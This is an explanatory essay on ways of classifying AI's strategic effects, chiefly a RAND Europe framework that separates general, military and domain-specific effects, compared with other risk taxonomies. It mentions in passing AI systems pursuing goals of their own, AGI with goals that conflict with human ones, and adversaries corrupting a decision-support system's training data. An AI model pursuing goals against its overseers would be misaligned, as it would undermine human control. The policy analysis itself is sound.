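# How to categorise AI's strategic impacts: general, military and domain-specific effects

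## What is a strategic effect of AI, and why sort such effects?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that perform tasks that normally need human intelligence, especially systems that learn from data how to do them. A strategic effect of AI is a change, good or bad, in a state's ability to reach its main goals or in the relations of power between states. Such effects can include faster economic growth, a new weapon that makes invasion easier, or a warning system that falsely reports an attack.

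Analysts sort the long list of such effects to study them and to decide who should deal with which. One scheme comes from *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the British defence and foreign ministries. The study separates general effects, military effects and effects specific to one domain or issue. The researchers define strategic advantage as a position in which an actor is more likely than others to achieve its objectives. They trace it to raw resources, such as population, industry and technology, and to skill in turning resources into results. AI can alter either, so a state might gain richer industries from AI and still lose strategic advantage because its defence ministry cannot buy software quickly.

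### Three levels of war

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* sets out the three levels into which armed forces usually divide their work. At the tactical level, units fight individual actions. At the operational level, commanders plan major operations and move scarce equipment between the units that need it. At the strategic level, governments choose long-term objectives and decide how to use military force, alongside diplomacy and trade, to pursue them.

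Steering a drone through the last part of its flight is a tactical use of AI. A human pilot usually guides a small attack drone by radio, and jamming can cut the link just before impact. AI guidance keeps the drone on its target after the link fails. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that such drones in Ukraine were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely piloted ones.

An operational example is the cycle in which American headquarters plan each day's military flights, which analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined in 2026. Deliberate planning takes 72 hours. The analysts argued that a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information and suggests options to a human decision-maker, could speed this up and free staff for other work. This is a projection, not the result of a trial. The nearest precedent is in targeting, where a US Army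 corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. CSET's analysts found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that only individual units hold.

At the strategic level, a government might use AI to judge whether a rival's troop movements are an exercise or the start of an invasion. The quality of that analysis could determine whether the government avoids a needless war or starts one. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Puscas listed forecasting tools and language models for intelligence work among the possible sources of miscalculation by states.

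The levels blur in practice, as the ministry concedes. For example, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon intended its Thunderforge planning system to help with strategic assessment as well as operational tasks, such as developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre of war.

A tool that soldiers use tactically can have strategic effects. The strategist Colin Gray, in his foreword to Finney's *On Strategy* (2020), insisted that the use of a weapon is always tactical and that only its consequences can be strategic. A million self-steering drones might decide whether a country survives, even though a single drone is a tactical matter. RAND's *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* describes larger consequences, including a shift in the balance between attack and defence, a faster spread of weapons, and more power for non-state armed groups.

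A useful definition of strategic effect must include only changes that alter what a state can achieve or how it stands against other states. Analysts will disagree about exactly which changes meet this threshold. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine went further than Gray's foreword and held that all tactical effort has some strategic effect. Taken literally, that would make the term too broad to mean much, since it would cover every rifle shot.

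### Why AI's effects are hard to sort

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that changes many sectors, as electricity did. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likened AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons, because AI improves other things, such as intelligence analysis, drones and hacking, and is not a military capability in itself. Black (2025), in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, preferred to compare it with the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

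A dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military ends, or both peaceful and harmful ones. It need not be general-purpose. Enriched uranium, for example, is dual-use because it can fuel a power station or a bomb, but it is not general-purpose. AI is both, and private firms invent most of it with commercial customers in mind.

AI's effects are hard to sort into tidy categories. The same language model may draft a hospital's letters and an army's supply orders, so examining the model reveals little about its effects. Effects in one domain can also lead to effects in another. Black and colleagues describe automation that costs people their jobs, followed by social upheaval and a loss of public order, of trust in institutions (including the military) and of the national will to fight. It is unclear whether to class this as an economic effect or a military one. They concluded that it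 is impossible to separate the purely military applications of AI from the wider effects of civilian systems.

Puscas found the same difficulty from the technical side. An AI system that performs badly in unfamiliar conditions may malfunction, which may lead one government to misjudge another, and that misjudgement may lead to escalation. This single chain of events fits under software safety, military affairs and, if the states have nuclear weapons, nuclear risk.

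### Risk and opportunity

Risk managers use the word "risk" more strictly than most people, who mean anything that might go wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose definition Puscas quotes, combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people gives 100 expected deaths a year, the same as a series of small accidents that is certain to kill 100 people a year. Few governments would treat the two alike, which is a reason to state probability and severity separately as well as together.

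For military AI, probability is harder to estimate than severity because many of the events have never happened. In their summary of priority issues, Black and colleagues graded only severity, on a scale from a disadvantage in competition short of war, through a disadvantage in conventional war, to catastrophe.

Puscas also quotes a looser definition from the International Organization for Standardization, in which risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This definition does not limit the effect to harm, and states have different objectives. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that Ukraine had sent more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months. A loitering munition is a drone that can wait or search for a target before diving into it. According to Rozouvan's unnamed defence source, the Hornet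 has a range of more than 200 km and most of the strikes used AI guidance. These strikes are an opportunity for Ukraine to hit targets it could not reach with artillery, but they are a risk to Russia in the strict sense, because they raise both the chance and the likely size of losses far behind the front.

Whether a change helps or harms a state depends on more than which side the state is on. Black and colleagues expect the same issues to become risks or opportunities depending on how quickly and effectively each state adapts. Some changes are bad for everyone. For example, no state gains when its rival's missile-warning system raises a false alarm.

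### Four ideas from nuclear strategy

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gain. Suppose an attacker values a province at 100, has a 90% chance of taking it, and expects losses of 40 from the fighting. The attack looks worthwhile because the expected gain is 90. A defender can deter by denial, building stronger defences that cut the chance of success to 30% and the expected gain to 30, below the expected losses. Or it can deter by punishment, leaving the chance at 90% but threatening retaliation that adds 60 to the losses, for a total of 100. Neither method requires nuclear weapons, but the attacker must believe the threat. Lonergan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, adds that the attacker must also believe it will escape punishment if it holds back. AI can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Fast, automated forces are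 hard to stop, which makes a threat of punishment more credible, but a rival may doubt that anyone could call them off in time.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends less on the size of the arsenal than on how many weapons survive. A state with 200 warheads that loses 95% of them in a surprise attack still has ten, enough to devastate several cities, while a state with 1,000 warheads in places the enemy knows might be left with none. This is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could weaken that protection by helping a rival find the launchers in large amounts of sensor data, but it could also strengthen it. Edward Geist, whose work Lonergan cites, argues that AI may make military deception more effective and so help deterrence hold.

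Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, treats these as two separate conditions, which specialists call crisis stability and arms race stability. When the United States and the Soviet Union defined the term in 1990, they mentioned only the incentive to strike first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). An earlier Carnegie Endowment (2013) publication noted that the idea's supporters had never settled on one definition. Strategic stability rests on mutual vulnerability, because neither side gains by striking first if neither can escape retaliation. By this logic missile defences can be dangerous, which is why the two superpowers limited them in a 1972 treaty. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, doubts that stability was ever the only aim,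 or always a desirable one. In 1961 Schelling, who is widely credited with the idea, advised President Kennedy to prepare for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining" over Berlin, with nuclear weapons as the means of bargaining. A state that protects distant allies with nuclear threats may want its rival to feel some danger, so some governments will see benefits as well as harm in a loss of stability.

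Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors and networks through which a state controls its nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars watch for incoming missiles, officers judge whether a signal is real, a leader decides how to respond, and protected links carry the order to the crews. The system has to deliver a genuine order even under attack and block every false one. An enemy that cut the leader off from the crews could disable the nuclear force without destroying any warheads. Lonergan names NC3 as a place where states might install AI, possibly even delegating decisions to it. The problem of calling forces off in time would be worst there.

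### What a classification is for

Sorting effects into categories can expose neglected ones, because a nearly empty row in a table is easy to see. Black and colleagues complained that debate about military AI focuses on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action, and on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Procurement, logistics and personnel management get much less attention, though AI may change them just as much. The researchers had hoped to borrow an existing scheme, but they reviewed about 200 sources, from a long-list of 1,500, and found no scheme that was comprehensive or universally agreed.

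Sorting effects also helps in comparing priorities. A ministry with one budget has to weigh faked videos against nuclear escalation, which is hard to do until both are described in the same terms. Puscas, however, built her taxonomy to prepare for confidence-building measures, which are steps such as information exchanges that reduce mistrust between states, and she left the choice of priorities to later discussions.

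Sorting effects can also help decide who should deal with them. A software flaw might go to a technical standards body, a rule on autonomous weapons to diplomats, and a change in missile warning to a small group of officials with the right security clearances. Even a logical category may leave a problem with no one responsible for it if the category matches no institution's job.

### Four tests of a good classification

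A good classification has a place for every effect, and its categories do not overlap. Two people who sort the same effects independently get the same result, and that result helps someone make a decision. Black and colleagues set similar requirements for their framework, including precise language, room for future technologies and, "where possible", distinct categories.

Agreement between sorters is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose two analysts sort 100 effects into three categories and agree on 80. If both used the three categories equally often, they would agree on about 33 by chance. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Black and colleagues had only four weeks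 for their whole study, and they acknowledged that this left little time to test the framework.

No scheme is likely to do well on all four tests, because they conflict. An "other" category ensures that every effect fits somewhere, but it doesn't help anyone make decisions. Broad categories make it easy to agree on how to sort effects, but a minister learns little from being told only that a problem is "military". Thirty narrow categories would give better guidance, but people would start to disagree about which effects belong in which category.

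Effects that fit more than one category are harder still to sort. An AI fault in a missile-warning system is a software, military and nuclear problem. If it is listed under only one of these categories, the offices that watch the other two may never hear of it. Listing it under all three solves that, but anyone who adds up the categories will then count one danger three times. The right choice depends on what the categories are for. Double counting ruins a comparison of risks, but for a government assigning work, having two offices on the same problem is far more tolerable than having no office on it.

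## How does the division into general, military and domain-specific effects work?

Black and colleagues built their categories for officials who deal with other governments. They explain that the British defence and foreign ministries commissioned the study in March 2024 as a first exploration of the subject. More detailed work was to follow and inform a British strategy for international engagement on military AI.

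### The complaint and the evidence

The ministries knew that most research had looked at the tactical level or at non-military topics such as AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or goals of their own. Black and colleagues added that the debate focuses too heavily on autonomous weapons and human extinction, on risks rather than opportunities, and on immediate results rather than the knock-on effects that may matter most in the long run. They still thought the popular topics were important. They also saw little point in the dispute between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about bias and privacy, since large governments and technology firms have the resources to work on both.

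The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had made a similar complaint that June but drawn nearly the opposite lesson (CNAS 2024). It also described a public debate dominated by two camps, but it thought both were neglecting catastrophic risks with consequences for national security. Analysts who follow different debates will therefore see different topics as neglected.

The evidence was broad for a study that took a month. Black and colleagues read about 200 sources and interviewed more than 50 officials and specialists from government, the UN, NATO, industry, universities and campaign groups. They also drew on seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. The literature review was a narrative one, in which researchers use their judgement rather than fixed inclusion rules to decide what to read closely. Most interviewees worked at British organisations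 and several others were European or American, so the team learned about Chinese and Russian views mainly from documents.

### Seven design considerations

From this material the team drew seven considerations for a framework. In plainer words than theirs, it should:

1. treat AI as a family of general-purpose technologies and as part of a "socio-technical system", in which people and organisations affect the results along with the machine;
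2. reflect deep uncertainty about how fast AI will advance and how fast armed forces will adopt it;
3. concentrate on the strategic level, while allowing that many tactical effects can add up to a strategic one;
4. look beyond autonomous weapons and global catastrophe;
5. survive changes in the technology, which rules out building it around chatbots or any other current product;
6. fit existing theories of strategy, deterrence and war, in precise language that a non-specialist can follow, with "orthogonal" categories where possible;
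7. leave room for knock-on effects and for feedback between levels and between military and non-military affairs.

Two ways of sorting are orthogonal if knowing an item's place in one doesn't help predict its place in the other, as with latitude and longitude. This is different from requiring categories to exclude each other. Every town has both a latitude and a longitude, and having a place in both isn't an overlap.

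The last two considerations are in tension, because feedback moves an effect out of the category in which an analyst first put it.

### The top level

Black and colleagues use only three bullet points of their study to divide AI's strategic effects into general, military and "domain- or issue-specific" ones. They give AI safety as an example of a general effect and nuclear deterrence as an example of a domain-specific one, but they give no example of a military effect and don't define any of the categories.

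Anyone who uses the scheme has to supply the definitions. A general effect, such as an unsafe model or faster economic growth, does not depend on military use. A military effect comes from the use of AI by armed forces or for military purposes. A domain-specific effect belongs to one warfighting domain or one issue, and has its own causes or remedies. A warfighting domain is a setting in which forces operate: land, sea, air, space, or cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum (the radio and radar waves that modern forces depend on).

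In the accompanying diagram, the categories come at the end of a chain. The chain starts with the nature and current state of AI, followed by its applications, such as decision support, process automation and robotics. Next is adoption, which covers how quickly and ambitiously an organisation takes up these applications and what helps or hinders it. The scheme therefore sorts effects rather than technologies. If two armies bought the same targeting software but only one had trained staff and usable data, only that one might see its strategic position change.

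### Inside the military branch

Nearly all the study concerns military effects, which the researchers describe as a subset of AI's overall effects. They divide military effects by what happens to the international system, by what happens to each actor in that system, by the type of actor, and by the type of relationship, from alliance to nuclear war.

AI can change the international system by changing who the actors are, how they govern their common affairs, or how they deal with one another. A technology firm with influence over how armies use its models is a new kind of actor. AI makes governance harder in areas such as arms control, because software is easier to copy and hide than missiles. To assess how AI might change relations between states, Black and colleagues took a list of factors that intensify or moderate rivalry from earlier RAND work and considered how AI might affect each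 one. Uncertainty intensifies rivalry, and AI could add to it by making escalation less predictable or reduce it by improving intelligence analysis. Economic interdependence moderates rivalry, and the American and Chinese AI industries still depended heavily on each other in 2024, although efforts to separate them were under way. The researchers could not say whether AI would intensify or moderate rivalry overall.

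#### Potential and propensity

In this framework, a single state's strategic advantage has two sources: its resources, called potential for advantage, and its skill in using them, called propensity for advantage. Potential sets a limit on what the state can achieve. Propensity is the share of that limit the state reaches, which depends on how well its government works and how dynamic its industry, universities and wider society are. The result of any particular contest also depends on luck and on what other actors do.

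The study gives no numbers for a state's potential or for the share of it that the state turns into results, but its description amounts to multiplying the two. Suppose a large state has a potential of 100 and turns 40% of it into results, while a smaller state has a potential of 60 and turns 75% into results. The smaller state is ahead, 45 to 40. If AI raises the potential of both by 10%, the smaller state stays ahead, 49.5 to 44. But if AI planning tools raise only the large state's share, from 40% to 50%, the large state moves ahead, 50 to 45. A badly run great power might therefore gain more from better administration than from better weapons.

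Black and colleagues divide AI's potential effects into those on society, the economy, the "defence enterprise" (the ministry, the armed forces and the arms industry) and military capability. For the first three, they list gains, losses and effects that could go either way. AI might improve hospitals and schools, or it might help extremists to recruit. Nobody knows which countries, beyond the United States and China, will capture most of the economic benefit. Defence ministries are small customers in a market that commercial buyers dominate, so they have less say over AI products than over warships. Military capability has nine components, including training, equipment and logistics. In logistics, for example, robotic vehicles could carry supplies over the last dangerous stretch to the front, so that fewer soldiers would have to guard convoys.

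Propensity covers how a state makes strategy, coordinates it with allies and across government, and carries it out by diplomatic, informational, military and economic means. A decision-support system could run a plan through many simulated versions of a crisis before anyone commits to it. An enemy would then have a reason to corrupt the system's training data, and the researchers advised keeping procedures that work without AI.

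Propensity also covers the signals states send each other and how they interpret them. It is harder to observe how much control humans keep over a rival's drones or command system than to count its tanks, and a software update could change that control overnight. According to the study, wargames at RAND and elsewhere suggest that conflicts can escalate rapidly when players fear, rightly or wrongly, that AI will give the other side a decisive advantage.

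Any advantage may be brief, as when Russia and Ukraine quickly copied each other's tactics for commercial drones. Secret battle-management software might be harder to copy, since rivals can't easily work out from the outside how it functions. The researchers were also wary of assuming that better technology decides wars. By their account, the United States and Britain have had clear technological superiority in every war they have fought since 1945, but have not won all of them despite winning most of the battles.

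#### Actors and stages of conflict

The study sorts states by size (superpowers, middle powers and small states) and by system of government (democracies and authoritarian regimes). A small state can use AI to make up for a shortage of soldiers, but it is less able to afford a bad purchase. Democracies tend to attract more AI talent and are more exposed to election interference. A separate group of non-state actors includes technology firms, extremists, criminal networks, armed proxies and aid organisations.

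The last division has nine stages, which run from cooperation to war and back: alliances, help for partner countries' forces, resilience at home, hostile acts short of open war, deterrence, crisis management, conventional war, nuclear war, and peacebuilding. AI brings both gains and losses at most of them. Language models could speed up translation in a NATO headquarters, but the forces of allies that adopt AI at different speeds may no longer work well together. A state that attacks a pipeline with a drone could blame a malfunction. In peacebuilding, the UN has used AI in Libya to hold large online dialogues that sought common ground between opposing groups.

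### The priority table

Black and colleagues chose ten issues for governments to act on first. Their severity scale has three steps: "significant" (a disadvantage short of war), "severe" (a disadvantage in conventional war) and "catastrophic". They also ranked most of the issues in words, as follows.

| Priority issue | Branch of the framework | Written ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation, such as deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) | National | Top group |
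| Economic disruption and economic warfare | National | Second group |
| Changes to defence productivity, mass and lethality | National | Not mentioned |
| Erosion of the rules-based international order | International, by actor | Second group |
| AI-enabled repression and its export | International, by actor | Second group |
| Stronger non-state actors, for example with bioweapons | International, by actor | Top group |
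| Changes in the balance between attack and defence | International, by conflict | Top group |
| Effects on escalation | International, by conflict | Top group |
| Effects on nuclear weapons and deterrence | International, by conflict | Top group |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), especially with goals that conflict with human ones | Macro-trend | Top group |

The researchers headed their table "risks and opportunities", but the grades measure only harm. The scale runs from disadvantage to catastrophe, so it cannot record a large gain in defence productivity. Productivity is also the only one of the ten issues missing from the written ranking. This is awkward because the researchers had complained that opportunities get too little attention. They would answer that many of the ten issues could bring gains or losses, depending on how well a state adapts. That is true, but a minister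 then needs to know how large the gain could be as well as the loss.

The selection is also partly circular. The team complained that debate among AI and defence experts was too narrow, then chose the issues that such experts found most worrying. Nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AGI were all in the top group. Autonomous weapons have no row of their own, so the team moved away from one of the two popular topics but stayed with the other.

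The researchers suggested that when the evidence is too thin to estimate likelihoods, as it was here, governments look for policies that keep regret low across many possible futures. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. Suppose policy A prevents 10 units of harm in one future and none in another, while policy B prevents none in the first and 30 in the second. A mixture of the two prevents 6 in the first and 24 in the second. The largest regret is 30 for A, 10 for B and only 6 for the mixture, so governments can choose the mixture without guessing which future is likelier. They can't do this calculation with the table's three grades, because the grades don't specify how much worse "severe" is than "significant".

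MIT's later *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a much larger panel of 272 experts. It surveyed them by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The survey asked how severe each risk could become and who was responsible for dealing with it. The RAND table has no column for responsibility, though the two ministries that sponsored it would have to divide the work.

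### Where the categories overlap

The third category combines two things that have little in common. The sea and outer space are places where forces operate, while nuclear deterrence is a problem with its own weapons, treaties and specialists. In a later chapter on lessons from other domains and sectors, Black and colleagues covered an even wider range, including civil aviation, social media and the internet.

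Warfighting domains are military almost by definition, so an air force's use of AI in the air is already a military effect. The researchers also made little use of the domain-specific category. Their chapters divide effects by actor and by stage of conflict rather than by land, sea and air. One of their few comparisons between settings is that AI is easier to train for the sea, which is relatively uncluttered, than for a city.

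The scheme spreads nuclear effects across several places. At the top level, they are the example of an issue. Within the military branch, they appear under strategic stability, in the checklist of things that moderate rivalry, under deterrence, as a stage of conflict, among the special worries of middle powers such as India and Pakistan, and in the priority table. An official who wanted to see all the nuclear effects would have to collect them from these separate entries.

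The military branch also covers many civilian matters. Its framework includes public health, unemployment and even universal basic income, because society and the economy are part of a state's potential. The researchers included them because they thought it impossible to separate military AI from the wider effects of civilian systems. If they are right, the distinction between "general" and "military" is of little use for categorising effects.

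Bioweapons and AGI are the oddest entries in a table about military AI. The study covers armed groups as well as state forces, so a militia that made a pathogen with AI's help would count. It adds that early evidence suggested such fears were overstated for the language models of early 2024, but this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The study acknowledges that AGI is not exclusively a military matter and includes it because it is so prominent in the debate. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and forecasts effects on economic growth, military capability and international stability. An effect on that scale belongs in every category, so the "macro-trend" row doesn't fit in a table of military effects.

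### Sorting six effects

The table below applies the three definitions to six effects that Black and colleagues discuss. The first two are opportunities, and the last column shows where each effect appears in the study.

| Effect | General? | Military? | Domain or issue? | Place in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software predicts faults in military equipment, so more of it is ready for use | No | Yes | No | Potential: military capability |
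| AI helps inspectors to check that states are keeping to a nuclear treaty | Yes | No | Nuclear | Nuclear war; global governance |
| AI helps a navy to find nuclear-armed submarines | No | Yes | Sea and nuclear | Nuclear war |
| A deepfake misleads leaders during a crisis | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly cyberspace | Society; hostile acts short of war; deterrence |
| Terrorists use a commercial language model to help make a pathogen | Possibly | Possibly | Biological | Resilience; non-state actors |
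| A government sells AI surveillance tools to foreign police forces | Yes | No | No | Systems of government |

Fault prediction is easy to classify as military because the user here is an armed force and the gain is military, though airlines may use much the same software. Surveillance sales are nearly as easy to classify. Police forces are not armed forces in most countries, so the definitions put these sales under "general". However, the researchers made repression one of their ten priorities for military AI.

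Submarine-hunting is a military use that also falls under domain-specific effects twice, once for the sea and once for nuclear weapons. This overlap is harmless if both the naval staff and the nuclear specialists hear about it. Treaty inspection is harder to place because it is a civilian use that concerns nuclear weapons. The study discusses it under nuclear warfighting, although the point of a treaty is to make nuclear war less likely, so a reader looking for opportunities is unlikely to look there first.

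The deepfake and the pathogen can't be categorised from their descriptions, which leave out facts that the category depends on. A prankster or an intelligence service could produce the same video, and it could mislead voters or a general. Sorting by maker, purpose or victim gives different results, and the scheme doesn't specify which to use. The pathogen would probably count as military if an organised armed group were behind it but not if a lone chemist were, though the disease and most of the precautions against it would be identical.

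### Does nesting solve the problem?

A defender of the scheme could reply that its categories are nested. Black and colleagues call the effects of military AI a subset, which suggests that military effects sit within the full set of AI's effects, and naval or nuclear effects sit within the military ones. On this reading, nuclear effects can appear at several levels without contradiction.

Nesting the categories handles the submarine example but creates two other problems. If the general category includes everything, "general" no longer distinguishes effects such as AI safety and economic growth, which then need another name. Domain-specific effects also don't all fit within the military category. Treaty inspection is a nuclear matter with no military user, and criminals who use AI to break into a power company's network are acting in cyberspace without fighting a war.

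A better solution, suggested by the researchers' own word "orthogonal", would be to give each effect separate labels for whether the use is military, which domain it belongs to (if any) and which issue it concerns (if any). Submarine-hunting would be military, sea and nuclear, while treaty inspection would be civilian and nuclear with no domain. This would make the analysis more complex. The study's three sizes of state, two systems of government and nine stages of conflict already give 54 combinations, without counting domains or issues.

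The lower levels of the framework already work this way, since any type of state can be at almost any stage of conflict. But the priority table lists each issue under a single heading. It lists information manipulation as a national matter, although the paper also discusses it under deterrence and hostile acts short of war. An official who read only the summary might assign deepfakes to the interior ministry and never tell the people who manage crises.

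The issue category is useful for choosing remedies. Black and colleagues advised working towards broad international norms for most military AI, but thought that nuclear and biological risks could not wait for global agreement. For nuclear risks, they proposed narrow talks among nuclear-armed states, for instance on keeping a human in any decision to use the weapons. For biological risks, they proposed that like-minded countries cooperate to stop terrorists from acquiring the means for a biological attack or misusing AI. The two issues involve different groups of countries, which is a practical reason to separate them from each other and from AI's other effects.

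### Caveats and later work

Black and colleagues would probably concede much of this criticism. They called the framework tentative, offered it as a basis for further debate, and said a study of this length could not rank priorities rigorously. They also counted deep uncertainty about AI's effects among their most important findings. For follow-up, they suggested workshops to refine the categories, wargames, and a map of the feedback between risks that different groups of experts study separately. A workshop could also test in an afternoon whether two analysts would sort the same effects in the same way, but they did not propose this.

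Black, the lead author, has made little visible use of the top-level division in his later work on the subject. The abstract of his 2026 chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, does not mention the three categories. According to RAND, the chapter still emphasises strategy and AI as part of a social and organisational system, but says more about what makes a country competitive, including effective regulation and access to talent, data and computing power. It also treats the race for AGI as a danger to international peace in its own right, a more definite place than it had in the "macro-trend" row of 2024. In his 2025 article on ethics, Black described the change that AI brings as a cognitive revolution, with faster and better decisions among its possible benefits, which fits propensity better than potential.

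Other RAND researchers have divided AI's effects differently. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, organised the military effects around four contests between opposing forces. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, grouped nuclear and biological weapons together, along with chemical and radiological ones. They considered how AI could improve detection and crisis response as well as make the weapons more dangerous.

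## What other classifications exist, and do they agree?

Black and colleagues' scheme is one of many. Other analysts sort AI's effects on security by the source of a fault, the kind of concern, the path from cause to harm, the potential death toll, or the stage of a system's life at which the problem appears. Most of these schemes list only risks, although some of the analysts also considered benefits.

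An example makes these classifications easier to compare. Suppose a government adopts a decision-support system that assesses a rival's troop movements in minutes instead of hours. The system works as intended and its assessments are accurate. The government benefits because it can respond sooner. But the rival must now plan for a faster opponent and buys a similar system, so in the next crisis leaders on both sides have less time to check facts, consult allies and negotiate.

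### Faults in the technology and threats to peace

Puscas divides risks into two clusters. The first, risks of AI technology, covers weaknesses that can appear in any application. Safety risks are unintended failures, such as when a system performs well in tests but badly in unfamiliar conditions. Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks, such as attacks on the data a system learns from. Human–machine interaction risks arise when people trust a system too much or too little. The second cluster, risks to global security, consists of miscalculation, escalation and the proliferation of weapons.

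The distinctions within the technology cluster help with choosing a remedy. As Puscas explains in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a short version of her study, the US Army's Patriot missile system attacked friendly forces in the early 2000s without a technical failure. Its operators trusted it too much and its interfaces were poor, which points to better training and displays. She contrasts this with software that learns a false connection, which operator training would not fix. For example, an uncrewed vehicle that often detects trees near a warehouse might come to treat the two as linked.

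Puscas's two clusters are closer to cause and effect than to alternative categories. In a footnote to the full study, she notes that taxonomies usually cover types, sources or effects of risk. Her technology cluster covers sources and her global security cluster mostly covers effects, so a fragile warning system that raises a false alarm belongs in both. She acknowledges that the boundaries are not always clear, and says she took the structure partly from a taxonomy of security risks to commercial space missions.

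The fast decision-support system shows why Puscas needed both clusters, because an engineer who looked only for faults would miss the problem. Nothing in the system is broken, so it doesn't obviously belong among the faults of the technology unless leaders start to trust it blindly. Puscas discusses decision support under miscalculation, because such tools can give leaders a wrong picture of the enemy, and again under escalation, because a faster war is harder to calm down. When the advice is accurate, escalation fits better.

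### Ethical, operational and strategic concerns

Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, sorted risks by the kind of concern they raise. The team finished its research in 2018, before today's language models. It listed 11 risks under three headings:

- ethical and legal: the law of armed conflict, accountability, human dignity, and human rights and privacy;
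- operational: trust and reliability, hacking and other attacks, and accidents;
- strategic: a lower threshold for using force, escalation, proliferation, and damage to strategic stability.

The operational risks correspond closely to the UNIDIR technology cluster, and the strategic risks roughly to its global security cluster. Only the four ethical and legal risks have no heading of their own in the UNIDIR scheme. The two schemes agree a fair amount, but they are not independent. Puscas cites the RAND taxonomy and interviewed one of its authors, Andrew Lohn. Another, Benjamin Boudreaux, reviewed her study.

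The schemes treat ethics differently because they had different purposes. Puscas was preparing for confidence-building measures, which rival states must be willing to adopt. Morgan and colleagues thought that China and Russia cared less than the United States about some ethical matters, such as citizens' privacy, but had good reason to care about operational and strategic risks. No leader wants weapons that an enemy can hack, or AI advice that leads to a larger war. The RAND headings therefore give diplomats a rough guide to where adversaries might agree.

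Sorting risks by concern is difficult because people have different concerns about the same risk. Morgan and colleagues conceded that many of the risks could go under several headings, and that the line between ethical and operational risks may depend on one's theory of ethics. One example is the risk of a lower threshold for war. If machines do the fighting, leaders may go to war more readily because fewer of their own soldiers will die. Human Rights Watch made the ethical objection that this would shift the burden of war onto civilians, but the study lists the risk as strategic.

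Concerns also change with circumstances. The team analysed about 1,600 responses to an online survey of Americans. On a five-point scale, agreement that it was ethically permissible to use autonomous weapons averaged 3.1 when the enemy was winning without them and 3.8 when the enemy was winning with them. The weapons are the same in both cases, so a label such as "ethical risk" doesn't describe the technology alone.

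The researchers also asked 24 experts which benefits and risks of AI came to mind. The most common benefit was faster decisions, with 13 mentions, and the most common risk was decisions made too fast, with seven. A scheme that records only risks would therefore leave out the benefit these experts saw in speed.

The interviews also provide a partial check on the headings. The team used factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for risks that the same people tended to mention together. They found three groups: vulnerabilities and dangerous errors, a greater chance of war (including overly fast decisions), and overconfidence in a system's results. The first and third groups are operational and the second is strategic, which gives some support to separating operational risks from strategic ones. But 24 interviews are very few for this method, and the three groups together explained less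 than half of the variation in the answers.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 many writers on AI divided its risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and surroundings, without misuse or malfunction.

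Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse by imagining that one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a terrorist without access to a model could not have misused it. Changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce a structural risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

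Their main historical example resembles the case of the fast decision-support system. Before the First World War, European armies planned to mobilise by rail on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not easily mobilise only part of their forces. On one prominent interpretation, these constraints helped to start and widen a war that many participants saw as defensive, even though the trains ran as planned. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

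Structure can also affect AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and early commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her in time for the emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched those brakes off because they feared that braking too often would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Armed forces face similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed.

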